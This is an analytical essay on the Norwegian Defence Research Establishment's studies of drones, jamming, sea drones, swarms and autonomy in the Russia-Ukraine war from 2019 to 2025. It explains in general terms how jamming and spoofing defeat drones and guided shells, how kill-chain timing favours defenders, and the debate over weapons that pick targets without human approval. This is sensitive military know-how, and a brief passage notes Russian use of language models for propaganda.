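# The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) on drones and autonomy in the Russia-Ukraine war

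## FFI and its work on drones up to early 2024

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt, FFI) is a state institute that advises Norway's Ministry of Defence and armed forces on technology, on what equipment to buy or develop, and on how the forces should change over the coming decades. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its researchers have also studied the war, including how both armies use drones (uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels steered remotely or by software). Norway borders Russia in the far north, and much of this work is about which lessons from Ukraine would apply there.

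### FFI's place in defence planning

FFI dates from 11 April 1946 and answers to the Ministry of Defence, according to Sikt's *Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI)*, an entry in a database of Norwegian public bodies. The ministry sends the institute an allocation letter every year. The letter for 2022, Forsvarsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev for Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt 2022* (2021), contains goals, performance measures and assignments. In its annual report for 2022, FFI said its purpose was to give political and military leaders timely, research-based and independent advice.

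FFI gives that advice, at least on the overall shape of the forces, mainly through a project called Strategic Defence Analyses, which it set up on 1 January 2021. The project's main product is the annual Defence Analysis (Forsvarsanalysen), first published in 2022. FFI's *Forsvarsanalysen 2024* (2024), a short version of that year's analysis, explains that the Chief of Defence, Norway's top military officer, asked for the project. According to the full report, also titled *Forsvarsanalysen 2024* (Skjelland, Glærum and colleagues, 2024), the ministry commissions the work and the Chief of Defence chairs a project council. The council's other members are the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the ministry's head of defence policy and long-term planning, and a research director from FFI.

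The people who will act on the advice sit on the council while FFI is preparing it, and they discuss with the researchers which topics to cover. This shortens the path from research to decision, but it also limits how independent the advice can be, since the customer is the organisation under study. Two practices favour independence. FFI publishes an open edition alongside the classified one, and it measures the forces against threat scenarios instead of their existing plans, so its verdict can differ from the Chief of Defence's yearly assessment.

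FFI researchers first build a set of scenarios, from pressure campaigns to a large attack, and work out what the armed forces would need to be able to do in each, and on what scale. They then assess what the present and planned forces can do. Finally, they compare the two and call any shortfall a gap. They normally look 20 years ahead because people, equipment and bases take a long time to build up, and they insist on a balance between the armed forces' tasks, structure and funding.

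All this feeds into the long-term plan, in which the Norwegian parliament sets the size, equipment and funding of the armed forces for many years. Parliament adopted the current plan in June 2024, and its revision falls in 2025 and 2026. The Defence Analysis 2024 was published on 13 February 2024, when the old plan was soon to be replaced and nobody outside government knew what the new one would contain.

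### How a drone attack works

The first-person-view (FPV) drone is the weapon most people now associate with the war. Its pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera, and it often carries an explosive charge. A related weapon, the loitering munition, flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, and destroys itself in the attack. *Beyond the drone line* (2025), an article in the defence trade magazine ESD, puts the rise of small drones at the centre of how the fighting has changed since 2022.

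The kill chain is soldiers' term for the sequence of detecting a target, identifying it, deciding to attack, striking it, and checking the result. One drone can find the target and stay overhead to film the result while another carries out the strike. Minutes matter because a vehicle may move away before it is hit.

A radio-controlled drone depends on two links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and one carrying video back. Many drones also need satellite signals to determine their position. Jamming means transmitting noise on the same frequencies, strongly enough to drown out the real signal at the receiver. It is a form of electronic warfare, which also includes deceiving an opponent's systems and locating them by their transmissions. Jamming is strongest near the jammer, so a drone attacking a vehicle with a jammer on its roof tends to lose contact on its final approach, when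 the pilot most needs the link.

This is much of the reason why both armies want more autonomy, meaning that the drone carries out tasks without a human steering it. Under plain remote control, the pilot flies the drone all the way to impact. With automatic guidance in the last stretch, the pilot picks the target, and software then tracks its image and steers the drone in, even if the link is lost. With machine choice of target, the software searches an area and selects what to attack, and no human approves the particular target or judges whether hitting it at that moment is lawful and sensible. The image recognition may be much the same in the last two cases.

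A swarm is several drones that coordinate among themselves and that an operator directs as one group. Drones that each have their own pilot are not a swarm, even if the pilots time their attack well.

### The drone report of 2019

FFI had worked on uncrewed aircraft since about 1995. *Dronestrategien* ("The drone strategy") (Hansbø, 2019) gives the clearest picture of where Norway stood shortly before the war. It responds to the national drone strategy that the Norwegian government published in 2018. Morten Hansbø worked at FFI but presented the report as a personal contribution, not as the institute's official view.

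Hansbø complained that Norway's drone work was fragmented. The country had capable companies, universities and public agencies working on drones, but each was too small to solve the whole problem, they partly competed, and no one was responsible for coordinating their work. In Hansbø's view, the government's strategy did not fix this. It had 25 measures, many of them promises to "facilitate" something, but no clear goals or deadlines and no new public money. The six ministries that issued it did not include the Ministry of Defence.

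The armed forces also had no strategy of their own for uncrewed systems. They had solid experience with small reconnaissance drones, including the Norwegian-made Black Hornet. But the money went to new fighter aircraft, maritime patrol aircraft and submarines, and Hansbø expected those commitments to restrict other investments for another 20 to 30 years.

The remedy Hansbø proposed was a joint civil-military effort:

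- One body, preferably a public agency, should act as "architect", with lasting responsibility for common data formats, interfaces, radio frequencies and procedures, so that drones from different owners could work together at short notice.
- The state should say plainly what it needed and when, and run a shared arena for its own drone use. Hansbø guessed that the whole Norwegian sector could carry only two or three new applications to completion at a time.
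- Test sites around the country should form one network, with Andøya in the north as a possible national drone centre. Public money would have to come first, since companies would not pay for a centre that had yet to prove its worth.
- Norwegian actors should settle on a small family of aircraft types able to cope with icing, strong winds and the loss of satellite navigation.

Hansbø wanted fewer operators per drone and software that did most of the flying, but with the amount of human control fitted to the situation and to Norwegian views of what is acceptable. He called this "autonomy the Norwegian way" (*autonomi på norsk*). In the long run, he expected combat to move too fast at times for people to take part directly in every decision. He also predicted that armed uncrewed systems would most likely be accepted as necessary and ethically defensible. This prediction about opinion does little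 to settle what role humans should have in the kill chain.

Hansbø's list of technical needs still looks right in light of the war in Ukraine. It includes resistance to jamming, navigation without satellites, automatic recognition of objects and control of many drones by one operator. Hansbø also noticed that civil and military needs were converging, and named the DJI Mavic, a Chinese consumer drone, as something both civil and military users could use. The timetable now looks too slow. Hansbø thought in terms of one or two decades, and doubted that the armed forces would be the strongest driver of drone development in Norway. In Ukraine the armies became the strongest driver within about two years. Hansbø also offered eight applications as a starting point for setting priorities, from avalanche search to finding targets for the Army, but none of them used the drone itself as a weapon. Hansbø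 did expect armed drones to become mature technology and probably part of how forces plan to fight, but only in the long run.

### What FFI said in 2022 and 2023

In the first two years of the war, FFI wrote about it mostly in general terms. *Teknologisk innovasjon i Forsvaret* (2022), an issue of the institute's magazine Viten devoted to innovation, offered the armed forces ten pieces of advice on new technology. FFI noted in its annual report for 2022 that it was following the war closely, and a year later it wrote that the uncertainty would very probably last and that Norway and NATO had to strengthen their defences.

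According to Skjelland and colleagues' summary, the Defence Analysis 2023 found that Russia's losses had fallen mainly on its land forces. Irregular methods, nuclear weapons, and sea and air power would therefore matter more in the years ahead, because Russia still had them largely intact. This was sobering for Norway because, although the war was going badly for the Russian army, the ships, submarines and missiles in the north had not gone to Ukraine.

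FFI researchers also appeared regularly in the press. Wicken and Beadle (2024) searched a Norwegian media archive for their study of expert predictions about the war, *Norske eksperters prediksjoner om krigen i Ukraina*. Between June 2021 and June 2023, they found 305 hits for FFI's Tor Bukkvoll, the third most among all the experts, and 94 for Sverre Diesen, a retired general at the institute.

Wicken and Beadle collected 173 checkable predictions by the ten most mentioned experts, including Bukkvoll but not Diesen, and counted how often the outcome an expert had called most likely occurred. The experts were right 81 per cent of the time, but always predicting "no change" would have been right 80 per cent of the time. They were right in only 48 per cent of their predictions about whether and how Russia would invade. Their descriptions of the war may still be excellent, but their hit rate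 is a poor reason to rely on their forecasts.

### The Defence Analysis 2024

Skjelland and colleagues finished their analysis on 21 December 2023, nearly two years into the war. They wrote that FFI had a lot of information, but not enough to draw conclusions about the full breadth of the war, so they offered ten "hypotheses" relevant to Norway.

One hypothesis directly concerned drones. It held that both sides' large-scale use of uncrewed systems had made the ground war more multidimensional and "radically more transparent", meaning it had become very hard to move or gather forces without the enemy seeing them. Related hypotheses held that forces need to spread out when the opponent has good sensors, plenty of artillery and precise missiles, and makes decisions reasonably quickly. Because Russian electronic warfare is strong, both military and civilian users were said to need robust communications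 and navigation. Rapid innovation was also considered decisive, requiring a national industry that knows the armed forces and quick ways to fund it.

Skjelland and colleagues drew two pieces of advice from the war as a whole that bear on drones. The first was that Norway should pay more attention, above all through surveillance and readiness, to limited attacks, such as sabotage, small raids or a few long-range missiles, and to hybrid threats, which mix military and other means. Russia might rely more on such methods because its conventional forces were weakened and tied up in Ukraine. Skjelland and colleagues saw no great dilemma in dividing resources between these threats and preparation for a large war, because their scenarios showed that forces able to handle high-intensity combat could largely meet the smaller demands too.

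This is convincing for equipment but less so for everything else. When FFI played through such a crisis in a separate game, the important factors were intelligence, cyber operations, public communication, doctrine and plans for civil-military cooperation. Buying fighter aircraft does not provide any of these. A few drones over a power station in peacetime would raise the same kind of questions, starting with whether the police or the military should deal with them.

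FFI advised the armed forces to work with Sweden and Finland, within NATO, to set a realistic level of ambition for high-intensity combat in the north. Until then, Norway should at least be capable of "denial" on its own territory. In many of the scenarios, Russia pushes its defences forward to protect the strategic bases on the Kola peninsula, just across the border. Norwegian forces would then have to keep track of the situation, hit the most important targets, halt an advance where the terrain favours the defender, and secure bases and transport routes in the rest of the country. The concept centres on F-35 fighter aircraft and long-range precision fire from the ground. FFI wanted Norway to have a minimum of this ability itself, since dependence on allies could limit the government's freedom of action.

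The planned forces had gaps when measured against the scenarios. The gap involving drones was Norway's lack of layered air defence for critical sites, and the drone threat was more prominent in the new scenarios than in the old. The other gaps included anti-submarine warfare, long-range fire against land targets and secure communications.

The analysis contains no plan for Norway's own drones. Its chapter on new opportunities deals with technological skills, artificial intelligence in support functions, distributed command, space, and low-cost missiles. The discussion of low-cost missiles comes closest to such a plan. Ukraine was firing 5,000 to 6,000 artillery rounds a day, and delivery times for heavy ammunition had reached up to 28 months, compared with 12 in 2014. Norway's advanced missiles are expensive, and bombs and glide bombs work poorly against a target with air defence, so Skjelland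 and colleagues suggested looking for something in between. Cheap missiles might help overwhelm the defences if fired in the same salvo as expensive ones, but they might also contribute very little if the defender shoots them down at once. FFI did not answer this question, which also applies to cheap attack drones.

FFI deliberately gave no advice this time on which units and weapons the new force structure should include, because the budget was too uncertain. A government-appointed commission had proposed nearly doubling it by 2030, an increase of 70 billion kroner.

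In a table of assumptions that could fail, carried over from the 2023 edition, FFI listed the belief that large, integrated combat platforms, including the main equipment of the Norwegian forces, will stay relevant throughout their planned lifetimes. This may be the report's most pointed remark about drones, although it does not mention them. If the belief is wrong, Norway could spend a great deal of money on the wrong things. FFI recommended only continuing research on how technologies combine and looking critically at the risk of bad investments before the coming purchases for the Army and Navy. Its own gap analysis still assumed a brigade with tanks and a navy with frigates and submarines.

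Skjelland and colleagues named military experience from Ukraine as a possible subject for further study. Seven months later, after close to a thousand days of war, FFI published a full report on the subject, *Erfaringer fra krigen i Ukraina* (Diesen, Karlsen and colleagues, 2024).

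## September 2024: lessons from a thousand days of war

Diesen and colleagues asked which lessons about tactics, equipment and training they could already draw from the war that would also apply outside Ukraine. In December 2023 FFI had thought the evidence too thin for conclusions about the war as a whole. When Diesen's team finished writing eight months later, they thought there was enough evidence for general conclusions on a limited number of subjects.

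### How FFI chose and rated the lessons

The team started from FFI's own studies and added military journals, think-tank reports, newspapers, interviews, podcasts and social media. All the sources were unclassified, so FFI could publish the full report. The team had to leave out special forces and intelligence operations because there was too little open-source information on them.

One difficulty was bias, because Western media mostly sympathise with Ukraine and give a lot of attention to Russian losses and Ukrainian advances. Establishing causes was even harder. If a Ukrainian drone attack wrecks many Russian vehicles and kills many soldiers, drones may now have a decisive and lasting advantage over armour, or that unit may have had a poor commander or neglected simple precautions that would have neutralised the drones. The wrecks would look the same in either case, so Diesen and colleagues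 wanted a fairly large number of cases that supported the same conclusion whatever the circumstances.

Studying more cases helps when a single unit is badly led, but it helps less when a whole army shares the weakness, because every new case then has the same flaw. FFI ran into this problem with air power. Russia's air force had played a surprisingly small part in the war, and FFI could not tell how much of this was due to poor pilot training, weak planning or better air defence. In such cases, it only described the consequences.

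Each lesson then received two ratings, significance and transferability. Significance is how well the evidence supports the lesson. Besides the checks on cause and context, the main test was whether several sources reported it. Transferability is how far the lesson applies to Norway. The lesson that land forces are important in wars over a state's survival was rated high in significance but limited in transferability, because no current threat assessment predicts that Russia will threaten the whole of Norway's land territory.

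| Lesson | Significance | Transferability | Main reason for the transferability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in land warfare | High | High | Norway has small forces and must match Russian technology |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | High | High | The coast would be central in a conflict with Russia |
| FPV drones | High | High | The advantages belong to the technology itself |
| Long-range missiles and drones | High | High | Russia would use them heavily in any future war |
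| Jamming of FPV drones | High | High | Electronic warfare depends little on local context |
| Jamming of GPS-guided weapons | High | High | Russia has invested in it for years, also on the Kola peninsula |
| Sensors joined to long-range fire | Very high | Very high | The lesson is general in character |
| Ukrainian use of AI | High | Limited | Norway has not settled its rules for weapons steered by algorithms |
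| Russian use of AI | High | High | It fits Russia's conduct towards the West in general |

The significance column does little to separate the lessons, and the reasons given for each rating are more useful than the ratings. The team rated all but two entries in the report high or close to it, partly because they had already dropped poorly documented subjects, but also because they applied the test loosely. They rated Ukrainian use of AI high because of the revolutionary effect people expect AI to have on society, which is a forecast and not evidence from the battlefield. They also rated Russian use of AI high, though they conceded that the material from Ukraine was limited.

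### Cheap drones in the land war

Diesen and colleagues described the fighting on land as a classic war between two states, with modern technology and improvisation added. They quoted a Wall Street Journal article according to which Ukraine was using about 10,000 drones a month, a number it could not have afforded at American prices. Russian jamming had also sent many American drones off course. A buyer can choose a few expensive systems or many cheap ones, and they recommended a mix, all with robust resistance to jamming. This is sensible but leaves open how to keep prices low, since resistance to jamming adds to a drone's price.

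Borrowing from the military writer John Antal, they wrote that an FPV drone has three advantages over a mortar: precision, persistence and psychology. The drone can hit a single point behind a ridge. If the target takes cover, the drone can wait or find another target. A mortar barrage is terrifying but ends, while soldiers who know that a drone may be nearby live under constant strain.

Shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles such as the Javelin have a fairly short range, and flame and smoke at launch give away the shooter's position. A drone pilot can stay hidden and strike a tank from above, where it is more vulnerable, usually for much less money.

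An opponent can jam an FPV drone's link fairly easily and can shoot the drone down. Crews in Ukraine had also begun to put cages of chicken wire and similar material over their turrets so that the charge goes off too early. Night cameras, electronic protection or automatic guidance can make the drone harder to stop, but each raises the price and so reduces the drone's main advantage. Drones also cannot match artillery's mass of fire over an area. FFI therefore concluded that FPV drones could not replace artillery, mortars or anti-tank weapons. This conclusion was reasonable in 2024, as the team cited sources from 2023 that attributed about 80 per cent of losses on both sides to artillery.

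The researchers expected drones to work best in combination with older weapons, because protection against one threat can expose a soldier to another. For instance, a drone can still reach a crew that hides behind a ridge from anti-tank missiles. The researchers suggested, as hypotheses for Norway to follow up, that its forces should develop tactics for such combined attacks and then reconsider the mix of ammunition in their stocks.

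The high transferability rating seems right for the price and precision of FPV drones, but less obviously right for their ability to fly in Norwegian weather. Hansbø pointed out in 2019 that Norwegian drones must cope with icing and strong winds, and the 2024 analysis of FPV drones does not discuss weather.

### Jamming and the answers to it

Early in the war, Ukraine had an advantage in cheap FPV drones, which it used in place of mortars and artillery. Diesen and colleagues wrote that much of that advantage was gone by 2024. Russia had far more jamming equipment than Ukraine, with more transmitting power and a wider range of frequencies. Its units had also learned to coordinate jamming with drone flights so that they did not bring down their own drones.

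A fix works only until the other side has countered it. If a drone unit moves its control link to a frequency the jammers do not cover, the opponent can extend the coverage. If the drone flies the last stretch without a link, the opponent can try to shoot it down or block it physically. According to FFI, the Russians rarely needed more than days, or at most weeks, to catch up with a Ukrainian improvement. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the US Congress in March 2024 that a new weapon's peak efficiency lasts about two weeks, according to a passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system is only about 2* (2024).

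FFI attributed part of Russia's lead to organisation. Ukrainian drone warfare had grown out of individual units adapting consumer technology paid for by donations. Russia had industrialised its effort and ran it centrally, which for the time being gave it greater volume and effect. This is in tension with a passage in the report's conclusions, which repeats the view that Russian institutions learn slowly partly because they are so centralised. That view came from a conversation Diesen had with the head of Ukrainian military intelligence in December 2022. Both may be true if a centralised system finds solutions slowly but spreads them quickly. That would be a reason for Norwegian planners not to count on Russian clumsiness.

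A transmitter on the ground can disrupt satellite navigation with noise or with a false signal. The false signal is stronger than the weak one from the satellite, so the weapon follows it and steers off course. Specialists often call the second method spoofing, but Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* counts both as jamming, and so did FFI when it described how Russia sent false position data to GPS-guided weapons.

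FFI reports that jamming had cut the hit rate of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, from about 70 per cent to 6. At FFI's price of roughly half a million kroner a shell, the cost of each hit would rise from about 0.7 million kroner to more than 8 million. A shell that resisted jamming could therefore be worth buying even if it were considerably more expensive.

The number came from a Russian book, and Diesen and colleagues cautioned that it depended on the source being reliable. Patt had given Congress the same two percentages, as Isegoria shows, so the Russian and American figures may well have one origin. Better support comes from confidential Ukrainian assessments, described in a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal reprinted, which put the hit rate below 10 per cent before Ukraine stopped using the shells in 2023. The size of the fall therefore looks right, but its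 speed is less certain. Patt said it took six weeks, the Ukrainian assessments indicate months, and the Kyiv Independent dates the sudden misses to March 2023, a year after the first deliveries.

Diesen and colleagues drew two conclusions. The first was that Norway should study resistance to jamming across all its forces together, instead of letting each service patch its own equipment. The second was that the weakness of the control link is pushing both armies towards drones that navigate and attack by themselves. FFI did not discuss the alternative of controlling drones by cable, although drones guided through optical fibre later became important.

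Diesen and colleagues also warned in the English summary that these findings were provisional, because "a new and final equilibrium" between measures and countermeasures had yet to emerge. This weakens any lesson about which side is ahead, including the one about Russia's lead in jamming. If anything, rapid change makes it more important that units can modify their equipment during a war, an awkward lesson for a country that spends years on each purchase.

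### Sea drones and the Norwegian coast

Ukraine lost practically all that remained of its navy at the start of the invasion and turned to uncrewed surface vessels. The Magura V5 is 5.5 metres long and carries 200 kilograms over 800 kilometres. The newer Sea Baby, from 2024, can carry almost a tonne of explosives about 1,000 kilometres at up to 50 knots.

Ukraine's first sea drones did well until Russia responded with barriers, jamming and false GPS signals around its harbours. Later models largely got past these with thermal cameras and remote steering, which made them much less dependent on GPS. Ukrainian sea drones hit the Kerch bridge between Russia and Crimea in July 2023 and closed it for a time. They also laid mines outside the barriers at Sevastopol, 250 kilometres from Ukraine's own coast, where no Ukrainian ship or aircraft could have laid them.

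The Russian fleet largely left Crimea for Novorossiysk, further east, and traffic to Ukrainian ports almost returned to its pre-war level. Diesen and colleagues called the drones a decisive factor but stressed that missiles, mines, surveillance and satellite communications were also necessary. They also saw the drones as a new form of an old idea. In the late 1980s the Norwegian navy had more than 30 small missile and torpedo boats for much the same purpose, to make coastal waters too dangerous for larger ships.

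From this they sketched a Norwegian concept. Missile launchers, some in ordinary shipping containers, would be placed back from the coast. Small patrols would operate surface and underwater drones among the islands, and mines would close the entrances from the open sea. Together these would protect the sheltered coastal route that allied reinforcements might use, and would free expensive escort ships for other work. FFI labelled the concept a hypothesis and gave it no significance rating, one of the few places where the rating system makes a meaningful distinction.

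The concept does not cover submarines, which the team said crewed ships would still have to hunt. That is a large exception in the north, where Russia still has its submarines. The Black Sea shows that a country with hardly any navy can push surface ships away from its coast, but surface ships are only part of Norway's problem.

### Long-range strikes and visible armies

Russia first aimed its long-range missiles and drones at military targets, then at industry, fuel and railways, and later at civilian targets too. Diesen and colleagues concluded that rear areas are no longer safe anywhere, and that Norway cannot protect every important fixed site because it is large and thinly populated and would need far more air defence batteries than it could afford.

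Cheap drones make this worse, because an attacker can send simple drones, or missiles without warheads, to make the defender use up valuable interceptors on harmless objects. FFI advised concentrating air defence first on the bases of Norwegian and allied fighter aircraft, and then on infrastructure the armed forces need, especially energy. Even if Norway filled the gap in air defence listed in the Defence Analysis 2024, many places would stay uncovered. For electricity, the team suggested small local power stations and household solar panels, so that fewer people would depend on any one target.

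The highest-rated lesson concerns sensors that pass targets directly to long-range weapons. The sensors detect an army as it gathers for an attack, and precise fire can arrive before its tanks do. Russia had responded by attacking with companies instead of battalions, since a smaller unit is a less tempting target. FFI took this to mean that technology favoured the defender for the moment, an argument it later developed much further.

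The effects extend behind the front. Traffic, tents and radio transmissions can reveal a headquarters, so commanders have to spread it out. Supplies should stay loaded on vehicles, because every transfer point is another target. Drones are part of this threat, along with satellites, radars, artillery and missiles, and the report does not separate their contribution from the rest.

### Artificial intelligence and human control

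Ukraine's military use of AI began in 2022 as scattered volunteer work. From 2023 the work became more systematic and focused mainly on navigating without GPS, recognising Russian equipment, and collecting and storing data. More and more FPV drones were getting modules that steer them through the last part of the flight. Diesen and colleagues noted that a computer able to recognise targets cost far less than fitting heat or radar seekers to a drone's weapons.

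They also wrote that Ukraine's needs had forced it to take legal and ethical shortcuts, especially with weapons steered by algorithms. That is why this lesson alone among those on drones got limited transferability. Norway would first have to decide whether a human must approve every use of a weapon, the requirement known as "man in the loop". Expecting pressure for strict rules or a ban, the team listed four arguments against them:

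- A system that defends a ship or a power station against incoming weapons may have only two to five seconds to react, too little for human judgement.
- Keeping a human involved requires communications that make a drone dearer, more complex and easier to jam.
- An international agreement would be very hard to verify.
- AI-guided weapons cause far less unintended destruction than traditional ones, provided the attacker tries to limit it.

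The first argument is strong but narrow. Shooting down an incoming missile is a different decision from searching a village for people to attack, and a country can allow one and forbid the other. The second describes a real military disadvantage, which the war has confirmed, but it applies less to a drone whose pilot has chosen the target before software takes over. The fourth compares AI with imprecise weapons, when the choice in question is between precise weapons with and without human approval. FFI's only reference for it is an undated item with no title. No side of the argument is presented in full here, and the team's recommendation was more modest: Norway should start work on the legal and ethical framework as soon as possible.

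The part on Russia covers only propaganda and not AI in drones, so the report cannot be used to compare the two armies' progress towards autonomy. Russian intelligence services used language models to rewrite Western news articles and spread the results automatically. A false story that President Zelensky had bought King Charles's estate Highgrove got 250,000 views in a day. Some attempts were clumsy, and one French article still contained the English instruction to the chatbot.

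### Conclusions and proposals for further study

In the final chapter, Diesen and colleagues attributed the technological changes to digitalisation, which had improved sensors, guidance and autonomy. The effects were greatest where an army combined several technologies in one kill chain and found new ways to use them. They noted that much of the technology was civilian, and suggested that, after crowdfunding, the war had produced "crowd development".

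They also argued that a technology both sides have may change how they fight without deciding who wins, since neither has an advantage. But wide use by both sides, in their view, suggests that the technology would probably have been decisive if only one side had had it. This is plausible for drones but goes further than the evidence. Armies also adopt things because they are cheap or because something better has run out, and the team attributed part of Ukraine's improvisation to its shortage of standard equipment.

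FFI took a middle position on whether expensive platforms have become too vulnerable. Ships, tanks and aircraft would probably not disappear, but they would need more armour, better self-defence systems or different tactics. Norway would need to review some of its older equipment with this in mind. The team found no clear reason in Ukraine to change the basic structure of the Norwegian land forces. This was a cautious step forward from nine months earlier, when FFI had only listed the belief in large platforms among the assumptions that could fail.

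They recommended five separate studies:

- the future use of autonomous systems on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere, including cost, law and relations with civilian society;
- a new concept for ground operations under the combined threat of sensors and long-range precision weapons;
- ways to distribute command and logistics;
- the protection of large weapon platforms, old and new;
- the balance between weapons that destroy physically and those that work through the electromagnetic spectrum.

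The first is the most relevant to drones. FFI now regarded them as a new main type of platform, comparable to classes of ships, and wanted to know what roles they should have and when to prefer mass over quality. It did not say how many Norway should buy or what the country should give up to pay for them. Some of the follow-up came in 2025, when FFI's *Forsvarsanalysen 2025* took up autonomy and swarms and Diesen's *Is a Re-Conceptualization of Land/Air Operations Required in View of Lessons Learned* returned to ground operations.

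### The Russian general who agreed

After finishing the work, FFI came across a new Russian anthology on the weapons of today's wars, *Algoritmy ognja i stali* ("Algorithms of fire and steel"). Its foreword is by Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of the Russian general staff from 2004 to 2008. Diesen and colleagues found the anthology's conclusions so close to their own that they added translated extracts as an annex.

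General Baluyevsky also described a transparent battlefield where troops must spread out, any concentration draws fire, and supply units are the weak point of a mobile army. Small drones hunt individual soldiers. He thought no other guided weapon matched the FPV drone's performance for its price. The Lancet, a small Russian loitering munition, had taken over some of the artillery's work against enemy guns.

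FFI cautioned that Baluyevsky no longer has an official role, so the foreword is not Russian military policy. It also noted that he went further than FFI in regarding the tank, and the idea of mechanised manoeuvre built around it, as outdated. FFI expected new technology and tactics to make manoeuvre possible again.

Baluyevsky and FFI also differed on drones themselves, though FFI did not point this out. Baluyevsky wrote that drones had begun to displace artillery and infantry weapons and destroyed equipment along the front with high reliability. FFI thought drones could only supplement those weapons, because jamming stops so many drones.

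The agreement is still useful evidence, because FFI had worried that Western sympathy for Ukraine distorted its sources, and a retired Russian general is unlikely to share that bias. FFI and the general hold opposite views of the war's politics, but both describe armies that cannot gather unseen, so the description is probably right.

The agreement between Baluyevsky and FFI does not amount to two independent studies, because both drew on the same war and may have relied on some of the same figures. The Excalibur hit rates in FFI's main text come from this anthology, although FFI says it discovered the book only after completing the report. The agreement also does not settle FFI's initial question of what caused the stalemate. If weak air forces and poor cooperation between tanks, infantry and artillery are partly responsible, Baluyevsky and FFI could both be attributing too much of it to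 drones and sensors. Baluyevsky was not writing about Norway, so the agreement has no bearing on FFI's transferability ratings.

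## Late 2024 and 2025: drone swarms and the advantage of the defender

In September 2024, FFI called for five studies, including one on autonomous systems and one on a new concept for ground operations. Work on autonomous systems had already begun in a project named Future Force, and a report on drone swarms came out on 17 October 2024. Sverre Diesen took on the study on the ground operations concept.

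### Forty drones and one operator

In *Using drone swarms with manoeuvre units*, Halsør, Bentsen and colleagues (2024) studied how a swarm could help a mechanised platoon or company, a small unit that fights from armoured vehicles, and how one person could control the swarm. FFI is developing such a swarm and directs the real drones through a control program called Valkyrie. For the experiments, the researchers connected Valkyrie to a simulator, so the operator had the same map and gave the same orders as in a live flight.

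They chose simulation partly because live trials are difficult. Peacetime restrictions on drones are often tighter in military areas than over uninhabited civilian land, and a realistic exercise takes a lot of people and equipment.

The swarm had up to 40 drones, each with a weight of less than 10 kilograms and a range of at most 10 kilometres. Some carried daylight and heat cameras, and the rest were loitering munitions, a type that FFI has flown in reality but never with a warhead. Uncrewed ground vehicles carried, launched and recharged the drones. The operator could order the swarm to search an area, follow a route or watch a stretch of perimeter, and each drone steered itself, working out its part from the positions of the others.

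The team played four scenarios. In the first, a convoy drove along a road and never fired back, which let the researchers test how attack drones home in on moving vehicles. In the second, a reconnaissance platoon with one crewed command vehicle, four uncrewed ones and a swarm secured the flanks of an advance against an enemy company. In the third, a similar platoon defended a base among civilians and five armed groups, only two of which meant to attack. In the fourth, both sides had the same vehicles and a swarm of surveillance drones, and each tried to find the other's command vehicle.

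One operator could usually manage the swarm, though with difficulty. Automatic recognition made this possible, because a drone that detected something sent the operator an alert and a picture to confirm or reject. Halsør and colleagues thought that without this help an operator could handle about five drones, which they called a flock and not a swarm. The load was also a little lighter than that of forty drones, since the drones took turns recharging and never all flew at once.

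The platoon advanced no faster than the researchers would expect of an ordinary reconnaissance unit. Its commander used the swarm to look at more ground and to be surer that it was safe. The researchers never played the same scenarios without a swarm, so the comparison of speed rests on their expectations.

Most of the problems came from the operator's limited attention. Civilians and warm spots in the terrain also set off alerts, and ruling out a false alert could require several looks from different angles. At one point an operator was so busy separating real targets from false ones that he missed important events elsewhere. The enemy could slip through most easily when drones flew home to recharge and others replaced them, because the screen of drones became disorderly. Small drones also could not see people inside buildings or under dense vegetation.

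At the end of the fourth scenario, both sides were pleased to have found the other's command vehicle, unaware that their own had also been found. The two swarms had almost flown through each other, but neither detected the other because their cameras mainly pointed down. The researchers concluded that a unit with a swarm also needs its own means of detecting and stopping drones, probably including a radar.

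They also concluded that a swarm finds more targets than a small unit can hit, so platoons and companies would need more mortars, loitering munitions and other indirect fire (fire at targets the shooter cannot see). A company of ten vehicles could carry a swarm of 20 to 40 drones by fitting two to four on each vehicle, instead of using special carriers. The operator should stay somewhat behind the front, because losing that person could mean losing the whole swarm.

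A simulation like this is good for finding problems in an interface, and FFI changed Valkyrie continuously as a result. It is much weaker evidence about combat. Few people played, the units were small, and the enemy had a swarm only in the fourth scenario. In the early runs, the drones could spot targets through trees. Halsør and colleagues describe no jamming or Norwegian winter weather in any scenario, and the estimate of five drones is an impression from the experiments, not a measurement. The finding about attention probably still holds in the field, because a real operator would be tired and cold, and requiring a human to confirm every target would lengthen the queue of alerts as the swarm grows.

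### Why Diesen thinks attack has become harder

In the follow-up study *Is a Re-Conceptualization of Land/Air Operations Required* (2025), Diesen, a former Chief of Defence, divides land warfare into fire, protection and manoeuvre. Technology has affected the three unequally throughout history. Attack consists mainly of fire and manoeuvre, while defence is essentially fire and protection, so a technology that makes movement more dangerous hurts the attacker more.

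According to Diesen, digital technology does this by linking sensors to long-range precision weapons. Launchers scattered over a large area can then fire at the same point without moving. A tank crew has to see its target, so tanks must drive to the same place to combine their fire. An army can therefore shift indirect fire much faster than tanks. Attackers have traditionally gathered a superior force at one decisive point, but Diesen argues that this no longer works because the defender can find and destroy the force before it has assembled.

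This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 40 vehicles must drive 20 kilometres to an assembly point at 20 kilometres an hour, which takes 60 minutes. A drone spots them after 10 minutes, and the defender needs another 10 to identify them, decide and fire. The first rounds land at minute 20, with 40 minutes of driving left. If the defender then destroys a vehicle every two minutes, 20 of the 40 do not reach the assembly point.

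Written generally, the attacker is in trouble when

time to detection + time from detection to impact < time to gather,

and the defender has enough ammunition to use the difference. Each of these terms can change. If the attacker blinds the drones for the first 45 minutes, the first rounds land at minute 55 and destroy only two or three vehicles. If the defender has ammunition for just five hits, 35 vehicles arrive. And if helicopters fly soldiers the same distance at 200 kilometres an hour, the flight takes six minutes, well under the 20 that the defender needs, although this ignores loading and the risk of being shot down.

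Under Diesen's new concept, units should therefore stay spread out and on the move in both attack and defence, because a unit that stands still and concentrated will survive only in permanent fortifications. The defender should use long-range fire to wear the enemy down throughout a deep killing zone rather than try to hold a line at the front. Units should attack only as a counter-move against enemy units that this fire has already weakened, gathering briefly to strike and then scattering again.

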